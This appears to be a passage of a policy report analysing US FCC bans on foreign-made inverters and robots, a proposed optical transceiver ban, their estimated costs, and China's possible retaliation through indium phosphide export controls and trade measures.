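Solar panels and batteries supply direct current, which flows one way. The grid carries alternating current, which in the United States goes back and forth 60 times a second. An inverter turns direct current into alternating current by switching it on and off very quickly and smoothing the result into a wave that matches the grid's. Inverters for batteries usually work in both directions, so the batteries can also charge from the grid.

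Most inverters now connect to a communications network (St. John, *Trump admin bans ‘new’ foreign-made inverters. What does that mean?*). The connection lets owners monitor their equipment and install updates, but an attacker could also use it. The security agencies warned that foreign makers, particularly in China, might be able to shut down solar plants or push extra power into the grid. *Foreign Inverter Ban* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies thought this could damage equipment and possibly cause a blackout. Grid operators keep reserves in case a large power plant fails, but someone with access to inverters at hundreds of sites might be able to switch off more power than the reserves could replace.

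This threat is easier to carry out than a kill switch in a transceiver. Many inverters accept remote commands in normal operation, whereas a transceiver maker usually has no connection to its modules after selling them. But there is little public evidence of tampering in either device. PV Tech reports that an Energy Department investigation found no malicious communication equipment in Chinese-made inverters. That finding is reassuring about hidden radios, but it is weak evidence about whether a maker could misuse the inverters' known remote connections.

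The agencies also argued that the United States depends too much on foreign inverters. They cited a figure from 2020, when manufacturers with American headquarters supplied only 7 percent of US shipments. American factories have expanded since then. The figure is also based on where companies have their headquarters, which doesn't matter under the ban. Inverters that an American company makes in Mexico would count toward the 7 percent, but the ban would treat them as foreign.

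More recent figures are specific to China. Joe Shangraw of the research firm Wood Mackenzie told St. John that Chinese makers have about 60 percent of the US market for inverters in large solar projects. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Sungrow, had 55 percent of world shipments in 2025, according to TaiyangNews' *US FCC Tightens Rules On Foreign Power Inverters*. These market shares are a reason to restrict Chinese inverters, but not those made by Germany's SMA or Austria's Fronius, which the ban also covers.

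### Which robots the ban covers

The security agencies feared that foreign governments could use robots to spy on Americans, or take control of them remotely. The ban applies to a foreign-produced robot only if it meets all of these conditions, which Morgan Lewis sets out:

- It moves around on the ground.
- It works at a distance from a human operator, following commands or its own sensors.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station.
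- It has a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls functions such as its navigation or data collection.

Arnold & Porter points out that the definition of robots includes robot vacuums, pool cleaners and lawn mowers as well as humanoid robots. A three-pound vacuum with a two-pound dock is over the weight limit. The definition excludes connected cars, trains, drones, underwater vehicles, medical devices and robots that stay in one place.

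A robot that patrols a data center would therefore probably need an exemption, but a robotic arm bolted to a factory floor would not. That exclusion could matter to American transceiver makers, who may need imported automation to expand their assembly lines.

Researchers can still import some unapproved robots for testing and development. Wiley's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) notes that the FCC has proposed cutting the limit on such imports from 4,000 units to 40 for equipment on the Covered List. Forty might be enough for a robotics laboratory, but if the same limit applied to transceivers, a data center company could test only 20 links of a new model before its supplier obtained an exemption, since each link needs two.

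### Early objections

Complaints about the inverter ban began within days. In *Concerns over lack of clarity, transparency as US bans foreign power inverters*, Bonner (2026) reported worries about how the government would apply the ban, including a complaint that there were "no objective criteria". Martin, a project finance lawyer, asked the FCC whether the ban covered inverters with only a wired connection, and the agency said it was trying to get an answer from the Department of War. He also asked whether a signed contract was enough to make an inverter "previously purchased", but the FCC had no answer yet.

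Data center companies with questions about a transceiver ban might likewise have to wait for answers from the Department of War, because the FCC does not write the definitions it enforces.

Investors were calmer, because approved inverters stayed on sale. John Miller of the investment bank TD Cowen told St. John that investors saw the ban as "kind of a non-event". Shangraw expected the ban to matter in the next year or so, as makers replaced their current models. It could matter sooner if new government requirements for cybersecurity or grid equipment made those models unsuitable.

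### The August revision

On August 20, 23 days after the listing, the FCC (2026) revised the inverter entry on the basis of a new finding from the Department of War. The revision made three changes:

- **Connection to the grid:** The ban now covers only inverters that turn direct current into alternating current, run in parallel with the utility grid and sometimes deliver power to it. The definition comes from UL 1741, a technical standard for such equipment. The department reasoned that a failure in other inverters would generally have only local effects.
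- **Communications:** Wired connections such as Ethernet now clearly count, and so does an inverter that can accept a communications component later.
- **US manufacturing:** An inverter that qualifies for a federal tax credit for domestic production, known as Section 45X, no longer counts as foreign-produced.

*FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters* (Casper, 2026) describes the revision as a significant retreat. But Mollie McCorkindale of PV Tech Research says in PV Tech's *FCC removes eligible 45X inverters from foreign ban, includes wired ones* that the ban now covers more of the inverters at large solar plants, which mostly use wired connections. Both are right, because the FCC released off-grid equipment from the ban but made it stricter for the plants that could do the most damage to the grid.

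The second change also undid some of the FCC's early guidance. The agency had told Martin that an inverter without its own communications parts seemed to fall outside the ban, even if it worked with a separate communications device. The new wording probably covers such an inverter, so a buyer who relied on the early guidance could have chosen the wrong model.

The tax credit exception has more to do with industrial policy than with cybersecurity. Congress created the credit to encourage American production, and in 2025 it excluded products made with "material assistance" from certain foreign entities. The Department of War concluded from this that Congress and President Trump had decided to treat eligible inverters as domestic. That may be a fair reading of their intentions, but an inverter can qualify for the credit without a test of its software.

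The exception gives inverter makers another way to qualify if they fail the usual test for a domestic end product. Transceiver makers could not use it because the credit is for energy-related products.

### Data centers and their power equipment

The July definition worried data center companies as well as solar developers. It covered equipment that could convert power in both directions and had a remote connection. Unlike the router ban, it was not limited to consumer products. Wiley warned that it could affect battery backup systems in data centers.

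A data center receives alternating current from the grid. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) keeps batteries charged and, if the grid fails, turns their direct current back into alternating current until generators start. Closer to the computers, rectifiers turn alternating current into the direct current that chips need. Operators monitor much of this equipment over a network, so the July definition might have covered it.

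The August definition makes that much less likely, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. A rectifier does not produce alternating current, and an ordinary UPS does not deliver power to the utility. The table shows how both definitions apply to new foreign-produced models that have no exemption. All rows except the last are for models with a Wi-Fi connection.

| Equipment | July definition | August definition |
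|---|---|---|
| Rectifier that supplies computer racks | Unclear | Not covered |
| UPS that powers only the building | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
| Battery system that also sells power to the grid | Covered | Covered |
| Inverter at a solar plant, with only a wired connection | Unclear | Covered |

Data center companies that build their own solar plants or large battery systems therefore still have to check their inverters. Approved models can stay on sale, and they have a waiver for software updates similar to the one for routers.

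The revision is an encouraging precedent for transceiver buyers because the government corrected an overly broad definition in just over three weeks. But the correction was relatively easy because grid-connected inverters pose a different risk from other inverters. Dangerous transceivers would be harder to separate from harmless ones, since the same model can link computers in an AI cluster or in a bank. The 3.2-terabit threshold would be a clear dividing line, but it is based on a module's speed rather than how easily someone could tamper with it.

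Six days after the revision, President Trump issued Executive Order 14420, which lets the Energy Department restrict transactions in foreign-produced equipment for the high-voltage grid. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the order's restrictions depend on a supplier's links to certain foreign entities and could apply to equipment already in service. A solar developer could therefore comply with the FCC's ban and still face a stricter rule from another department. The same could happen to data center companies if Commerce revived its shelved rule on networking equipment.

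### What the category bans might cost

The FCC did not publish a cost estimate for the router ban. In September, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include affected companies such as Amazon and Google, published one for the category bans. *The Supply Chain Costs of the FCC's 2026 Covered List Regime* (2026), by CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates costs over five years under the current rules and two alternatives: adopting the FCC's further proposals, or limiting the bans to production in adversary countries.

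| What the estimate covers | Five-year cost or saving |
|---|---|
| Bans based on place of production | $4.4 billion cost |
| All of the 2026 Covered List actions | $5.3 billion cost |
| The same, plus the proposed rules | Up to $7.7 billion cost |
| Allowing production in friendly countries | $4.3 billion saving |

If the whole $4.3 billion saving comes out of the $4.4 billion cost of these bans, then about 98 percent of that cost comes from excluding products made in friendly countries, and banning only products made in adversary countries would cost about $100 million. Keeping out products such as German inverters and Taiwanese routers would then have to bring $4.3 billion in benefits to justify the cost.

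That result would probably not hold for transceivers. Router buyers can choose established American and Taiwanese brands, but Chinese companies supply most of the fastest transceivers. A ban aimed only at China would therefore account for much more of the total cost. Wagener's study predates any transceiver ban, so its totals do not include one.

Most of the gap between CCIA's cost estimate and the FCC's comes from the category bans. The FCC's estimate of $489 million covers only the rules it adopted on July 22, which do not include those bans. CCIA (2026) says this figure substantially understates the cost of the broader regime, which it puts at $5.3 billion, about eleven times as much. The bans account for $4.4 billion of that total, and the remaining $900 million is nearly twice the FCC's figure.

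The $4.4 billion estimate also depends on how readily the government grants exemptions. If the Department of War quickly approved most suppliers from friendly countries, those suppliers would face little more than paperwork and spending on the American factories they promised. If approvals were slow, buyers could lose access to new products for months, and the cost might be higher than CCIA expects.

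CCIA has an interest in a high estimate because it was asking the FCC for changes. On the day it released the study, CCIA (2026) filed comments urging the agency to focus on foreign adversaries. The numbers may be right, but this interest is a reason to treat them as the industry's case until there is an independent estimate.

### A narrower ban and its gaps

The Disruptive Competition Project's *A Tailored Approach to Meet National Security Objectives* (2026), an article on a CCIA website, asks why a trusted company's router from Japan or Taiwan should face the same restriction as one from ZTE. It proposes targeting countries, companies and technologies that pose identifiable risks.

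The effect on transceivers would depend on the details of such a policy. The alternative in Wagener's study would allow production in friendly countries while keeping the bans on named companies. Innolight could then keep selling modules from Thailand unless the government also named it. The article also mentions equipment "tied to a foreign adversary". A rule based on that wording would probably cover the Thai factory too, and it fits the security argument better.

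The European Union chose a narrower measure for inverters. PV Tech reports that the EU barred its funds from supporting energy projects with Chinese-made inverters, but did not exclude products from other countries. Private projects could still buy Chinese inverters with their own money. A similar US measure for transceivers would be closer to the Senate bill on federal purchases than to the FCC's draft.

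The broad US ban is harder to evade than a narrow one, but it still leaves a gap for Chinese parts. For example, an inverter assembled in Ohio could have $1,000 worth of parts, including $700 of American ones and a $20 communications board from China. It would count as domestic because 70 percent of its component cost is American, above the 65 percent threshold, even though the board is the part an attacker would most want to control. The FCC's rule on parts would not exclude the board either, unless its digital hardware came from a listed company. A transceiver with a cheap Chinese microcontroller could be allowed in the same way.

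The bans also do not apply to federal government purchases, according to an FCC fact sheet (FCC, 2026). Morgan Lewis notes that separate procurement rules may restrict those purchases. Without such rules, a federal agency could buy a new foreign inverter that a private solar company could not.

### The dispute over the method

Critics also object to how the government makes these decisions. In *The FCC Got the Router Ban Wrong. It Knew Better*, Wallsten (2026) complained that the FCC had acted on routers without public comment, a published cost-benefit analysis or a broad transition process. Casper reports that Anna Gomez, a Democratic FCC commissioner, supports protecting American networks from foreign adversaries but says companies are worried about the "haphazard and chaotic" way the list has changed.

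The inverter case supports Gomez's criticism. A week or two of consultation with solar companies and their lawyers could have raised several of the questions that the August revision settled. If officials feared that a public consultation would set off a rush to get new models approved before the ban, a short private one might have been enough.

FCC Chairman Brendan Carr disagrees. At a press conference on September 30, he said the Covered List process was "working exceptionally well" (Neenan, 2026, *Carr Defends Covered List Expansions*). When the FCC listed inverters and robots, Carr said the agency was helping to secure critical supply chains and acting in step with the security agencies. The best argument for his position is speed, since the FCC could block new models first and fix mistakes later. Goel and colleagues call the method "brutally fast", which helps if the threat is urgent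 but hurts a company about to launch a product.

The White House defends the FCC's bans by crediting them with investment. It does not appear to have published a list of projects to support this claim, and some of the investment in inverters began before the ban. PV Tech credits the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act with encouraging more American inverter production, and its research arm expected annual capacity to reach 40 gigawatts by the end of 2026. GE Vernova had already opened an inverter factory in Pittsburgh when the ban began. The ban may still lead such companies to expand further.

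The claim about investment also changes what the bans are supposed to achieve. Badgi, writing for CSIS in October, treats the Covered List as a matter of economic policy as well as national security. Exempting a trustworthy foreign supplier does not harm security, but it gives up some leverage if the government also wants to bring factories to the United States. The government would then have a reason to demand a production plan even from suppliers it trusts. Coherent and Lumentum could face that demand under a transceiver ban.

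## China's response and its means of retaliation

China has threatened to respond to a transceiver ban but has not said how. Its reactions to the FCC's earlier bans give some idea of what it might do. It could also retaliate through the transceiver supply chain, because American manufacturers depend partly on China for indium phosphide, the material in many of their lasers.

### What Beijing has said about the draft

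In August 2026 the Chinese embassy in Washington warned that China would respond if the ban did "material harm" to its interests. Whether it did would depend on the ban's terms. At their first-quarter rate, Innolight's American sales come to about 48 billion yuan a year. Under a ban on new models, Innolight would lose about 4.8 billion yuan in the first year if those models made up 10 percent of those sales, and about 43 billion if they made up 90 percent. A ban on 3.2-terabit modules alone would cost it almost nothing before 2028, so Chinese officials who wanted to avoid a fight could say that no material harm had occurred yet.

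The embassy's November statement, as quoted in a Reuters story on AsiaOne, said Beijing "firmly opposes the US overstretching the concept of national security" and would continue to do what was necessary to defend Chinese companies. It did not repeat the condition or name any countermeasure.

State media have mostly argued that the ban would hurt the United States. Science and Technology Daily's *Banning New Chinese-made Optical Transceivers Is a Blunder* (2026) quotes an analyst who makes much the same overstated forecast as the networking vendor, that American data centers will "literally grind to a halt". If Chinese officials believe this forecast, they have less reason to retaliate quickly, since they could wait for American buyers to get the ban reversed.

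### From protests to countermeasures

On July 30, two days after the FCC added foreign-made inverters and robots to its Covered List, China's commerce ministry demanded that it revoke the measures and threatened "resolute countermeasures" (Xinhua's *China says U.S. FCC's "Covered List" expansion discriminates against Chinese products* (2026)). The ministry's Chinese text accused the FCC of discriminating against Chinese companies while claiming "non-discrimination", so leaving China's name out of a ban on a product category does little to placate Beijing.

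China announced its countermeasures on August 5. Xinhua's *China rolls out countermeasures against U.S. restrictive measures* (2026) lists five kinds, and Jiemian News' *中国宣布5项对美反制措施* (2026) reproduces several of the orders with their legal basis.

| Countermeasure | Legal basis |
|---|---|
| Strict case-by-case review of exports to the United States of controlled drones, key drone parts and related technology | Export Control Law |
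| Ban on dealings with Compliance Testing LLC, an Arizona company that Beijing accuses of helping the FCC | Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law |
| Ban on dealings with six US organizations and companies that Beijing accuses of supporting sanctions over Xinjiang | Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law |
| National security investigation of imported printers and copiers with foreign software | Foreign Trade Law |
| Suspension of follow-up factory inspections by US-based certification bodies | China's compulsory product certification system |

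By then, 226 days had passed since the drone listing and 135 since the router listing, but only eight since the inverter and robot listings. The ministry cited all four listings as grievances. It is hard to tell which mattered most, because the package was also a response to a separate American action. Associated Press' *China announces countermeasures against Washington* (2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security had just added 43 Chinese companies to a list that blocks imports made with forced labor. It did so one day after senior trade officials from the two countries held a video call.

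The size of the economic damage doesn't seem to have determined whether Beijing retaliated. *China vows to protect firms after US robot, inverter import bans* (Tao, Chi and Ma, 2026) cited analysts who expected the July bans to have a limited impact, but Beijing retaliated within a week of its publication. The embassy's condition may therefore be easier to meet than it sounds.

Reuters had revealed the draft transceiver ban the day before the countermeasures, but the ministry did not list it among its grievances. The ministry did promise further countermeasures if Washington insisted on "new restrictive measures", whether or not they caused material harm, and a transceiver ban would clearly be such a measure.

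The ministry called its response "generally restrained", according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026). That seems fair, since the package contained no new tariffs or rare-earth controls and did not touch the large American technology companies. Its certification measure could still be a nuisance, because it affects American electronics makers that need Chinese safety certificates (Wu and Leung, *China announces countermeasures against Washington*, 2026).

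Beijing responded differently when the FCC voted in late October to stop recognizing testing laboratories in China from December 1, 2028. A foreign ministry spokesman condemned the FCC's actions (China Daily's *China slams US restrictions on Chinese telecom carriers, testing labs* (2026)). The commerce ministry threatened "further necessary measures" but said it was open to talks, according to Global Times' *China urges US to immediately revoke FCC restrictions on Chinese testing labs* (2026). Ten days later, China extended its side of the trade truce. No specific countermeasure to the laboratory rule appears to have been reported by early December.

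One reason may be that the rule leaves two years for negotiation. A ban limited to 3.2-terabit transceivers would not cost Chinese companies much for a similar period, so China might also respond to it with a protest instead of immediate retaliation.

### Why lasers need indium phosphide

Silicon can guide light and vary its brightness, but it produces light very poorly. When an electron in silicon gives up energy, almost all of that energy becomes heat. In indium phosphide and related compounds, much of it becomes light. Manufacturers can add gallium and arsenic to tune the light to wavelengths of about 1.3 or 1.55 micrometers, which travel well through glass fiber. They grow these light-emitting layers on a thin disk of indium phosphide, called a substrate, because its atoms have almost the same spacing as those in the layers. The spacing would not match on a silicon disk, and the resulting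 defects would ruin most lasers.

*The Material Crunch* (Zhou, 2026) estimates that more than half of the optical chips in high-speed modules are made on indium phosphide (InP). *China squeezes InP supplies, jolting US-Taiwan optics chain* (Yang, 2026) describes InP as having no substitute in photonics, which is true of most longer links in a data center, though some short ones use gallium arsenide lasers. Gallium arsenide wouldn't be a safe alternative in a trade dispute, because China began requiring licenses for gallium exports in 2023.

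### China's share of the metal and the substrates

China produces about 70 percent of the world's indium, a byproduct of zinc refining, but a smaller share of the finished indium phosphide substrates. According to *China’s control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout* (Chen and Mo, 2026), Japan's Sumitomo Electric and California's AXT make almost 80 percent of the substrates, and Japan's JX Advanced Metals makes around 10 percent. AXT manufactures mostly in China, but it is the smaller of the top two, so its share must be below 40 percent. Even if Chinese-owned companies made all the remaining substrates, China's share would be no more than about half.

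Indium phosphide substrates still give China more leverage than indium itself. The compound is about 79 percent indium by weight, so a planned Chinese plant that will make 40 tons of crystals a year will need about 32 tons of the metal. Countries other than China produce roughly 300 tons of indium a year. Most indium goes into displays, but laser companies could afford to outbid display makers for what they need. China's ability to grow near-perfect crystals is harder to replace, and analysts told Chen and Mo that a new substrate plant usually takes two to three years.

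### The controls already in place

In February 2025, China began requiring licenses to export indium phosphide, related production technology and some chemicals used to make it. AXT received no export permits until late June. Its indium phosphide revenue for that quarter was only $3.6 million, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT returns to profit, driven by record quarterly revenue from InP*.

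The delays also affected customers outside China. Coherent, a major AXT customer, warned investors of a shortage in early May 2026, and the delays disrupted supplies to the Taiwanese companies VPEC and LandMark. The average price of a six-inch wafer rose 250 percent to $5,000.

American manufacturers can't build lasers from wafers that are waiting for a Chinese license, and this matters more than the price of the wafers. If each laser chip takes up half a square millimeter and half of the wafer yields usable chips, a six-inch wafer provides about 17,700 lasers, at 28 cents of substrate each. A module with eight lasers would then contain about $2.30 worth of substrate, a tiny part of an $800 module, so manufacturers could easily pay several times the current price.

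Supply has improved since the spring. China began approving a new batch of exports in late May, though industry sources considered the relief limited (Han, 2026, *China's InP export relief falls short, suppliers race to secure 2027 supply*). AXT's indium phosphide revenue reached a record $54.3 million in the third quarter (Semiconductor Today, *AXT’s revenue grows 162% year-on-year to record $73.4m in Q3*). The record may not reflect a recovery in exports, because Chinese customers accounted for more than half of AXT's total revenue in the previous quarter, and sales inside China need no permit. CFi.CN, a Chinese financial site, reported that AXT has most of the permits it needs for the fourth quarter, which is more encouraging if correct (*AXT磷化铟爆发式增长 光互连核心供应商地位夯实*, 2026).

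Chinese authorities have also stepped up checks on indium metal exports, leading some buyers to fear formal controls on it as well (AsiaOne's *China tightens indium export checks as AI demand increases* (2026)).

### What an export ban would do

According to one of Reuters's sources, the American companies that lobbied against the transceiver measure warned that China could retaliate by banning indium phosphide exports. China does not appear to have made this threat publicly. The companies have an interest in stressing the measure's dangers, but the existing permit delays make their warning credible.

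A Chinese export ban would hit Coherent and Lumentum, the companies that are supposed to replace Innolight and Eoptolink. They would need more lasers just as they lost part of their supply of substrates. Lumentum is already sold out through 2028 despite quadrupling its output.

To see how large the loss might be, suppose the world makes 100 substrates. Sumitomo makes 45, AXT 35, JX 10 and Chinese-owned companies 10. Assume AXT exports half its production, the Chinese-owned companies export nothing and the Japanese companies sell nothing to China.

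- **All users outside China** start with 72.5 substrates and lose 17.5, or 24 percent.
- **Companies that buy on the open market** are worse off, because Sumitomo uses much of its output itself. If it keeps half, these buyers start with 50 substrates and lose 35 percent.

The split between companies is invented, but it fits the published shares. In this example, the 17.5 substrates that AXT could no longer export would also be available to Chinese laser makers. Beijing wants these companies to depend less on foreign suppliers.

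Coherent is expanding its Texas plant. It planned to double its indium phosphide wafer capacity in 2026 and more than double it again by the end of 2027. This would help if the new capacity is for growing substrates, but if it is for making lasers from bought substrates, Coherent will need more imports.

Retaliation would hurt China too. Innolight, China's largest module maker, depends on foreign lasers, so a complete export ban could leave it short of parts. The ban would also give foreign customers a strong reason to pay for new plants outside China. LandMark signed a long-term supply contract with Sumitomo in April.

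Slower or more selective permits would avoid much of this damage. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm Albright Stonebridge Group told Chen and Mo that Beijing can "slow or condition" exports of such materials without blocking finished photonics products. It could, for example, license substrates for lasers that go to Innolight and delay the rest. This seems more likely than an outright ban. In August, after the FCC shut out new foreign drones, Beijing similarly tightened licensing for the parts that American drone makers might need to build their own.

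### Rare earths and the 2025 truce

Rare earths are a much more powerful means of retaliation. These metals are used in many products, including the magnets in electric motors, and China dominates their refining. In April 2025 it imposed export controls on some of them, which disrupted the car, semiconductor and aviation industries. In October it greatly widened these controls and added others on some industrial diamonds and battery technology.

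China paused the October measures for a year after Trump and Xi met in South Korea (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The United States suspended some of its own restrictions in return, and the Commerce Department then shelved its data center rule. China therefore has good reason to think that mineral controls can change American technology policy.

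Restoring the October controls in a dispute about transceivers, a single kind of network part, would be risky. It would hurt industries around the world and probably end the truce, which also benefits China. Restricting indium phosphide would be a more proportionate response. The truce has not stopped China from controlling that material, and permit delays continued well into 2026.

### Other legal tools

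China's unreliable-entity list lets the commerce ministry restrict a foreign company's trade with China and investment there. China has suspended measures against 11 American companies on that list, and 16 on a separate export control list, until January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). Beijing could bring the measures back by letting the suspension lapse, and it could also list new companies. Coherent would be an exposed target because it has factories in China and would gain from a transceiver ban.

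The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law applies to people and organizations that help foreign governments act against China. The order against Compliance Testing shows that Beijing will use it against a company for working with the FCC. A laboratory or consultant that gave the agency evidence against Chinese transceivers could face the same treatment.

China also restricts foreign technology in its own data centers. In 2023 its internet regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from the American company Micron, saying the chips posed a security risk. In November 2025, Reuters reported that the government had told state-funded data centers to stop using foreign AI chips. A similar rule against American switches or optical parts would be an obvious reply to a transceiver ban, but the earlier restrictions have left less American business to target.

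The printer investigation could become a model for wider import limits. It is the first national security investigation under China's foreign trade law. It should end within 12 months unless the ministry extends it. The ministry will examine how far China depends on imports and whether domestic companies could meet the country's needs. If it concludes that foreign printer software is a threat, it could use the same reasoning to restrict foreign network equipment.

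### The argument about national security

Beijing argues that Washington uses national security as a pretext to suppress Chinese competitors. The commerce ministry described robots and inverters as ordinary traded goods that benefit both sides, and accused the United States of pursuing "decoupling".

The US government has defended earlier bans by saying that foreign products create risks of spying, sabotage and dependence. It has not publicly made that case for transceivers. The White House's November remark about jobs and factories lends some support to Beijing's complaint, because jobs have little to do with whether a product is a security risk.

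But Beijing's own printer investigation weakens its argument. The investigation covers equipment whose embedded software a foreign company or individual "developed, tested or maintained", wherever the company is based. That is broader than a rule about products from rival countries, and it reflects much the same worry about firmware as the case against Chinese transceivers. The ministry has published no evidence of a malicious printer either, only "preliminary information" that such equipment may affect national security.

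### The three summits of 2026

The year's first summit took place in Beijing on May 14 and 15. American and Chinese trade negotiators had discussed indium phosphide in Seoul beforehand, and Coherent's chief executive, Jim Anderson, traveled to China with Trump's delegation partly to raise the permit delays, according to Chen and Mo. The new approvals followed about two weeks later. The timing suggests that the talks helped, though neither government seems to have said so. If the talks did help, Beijing has treated the permits as something to bargain with.

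Xi visited Washington in September, after the draft became public. In August, Tom's Hardware had described photonics as a bargaining chip for that summit. On September 23, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the US and China would extend their truce from November 10 to January 10, 2027, while they explored a bigger deal (ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026)). The two countries also proposed $60 billion of reciprocal tariff cuts but had not finalized them by November.

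China put its part of the extension into effect on November 9. *China extends pause on US tariffs* (Ma, 2026) reports that Washington also extended its suspensions, after a video call between trade officials. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) identifies the new deadline and export controls as two of the main issues for the third summit.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, one day after Reuters reported that the transceiver measure was moving forward. The meeting was friendly, but disputes over AI chips and export controls remained, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026) reported that the meeting brought no tariff changes.

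There appears to be no public report that either side raised the transceiver plan in September or November. They may have discussed it privately, since both had reason to. But because there is no public commitment, the FCC could publish a ban without openly breaking a summit promise. Beijing might still call a ban a breach, since it said in August that the FCC's earlier bans violated the leaders' "important consensus".

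Analysts disagree more about how long the truce between the US and China will last than about who is winning. Those quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from the three meetings while Xi had strengthened his position. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites new American curbs on AI chips and the unfinished tariff deal as threats to the truce.

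As of early December 2026, the truce is still in force. If the FCC keeps to its year-end timetable, it will publish the ban shortly before January 10, when China must decide whether to renew its suspensions of tariffs, port fees, mineral controls and measures against American companies. Beijing could then retaliate by letting just one of these suspensions lapse.
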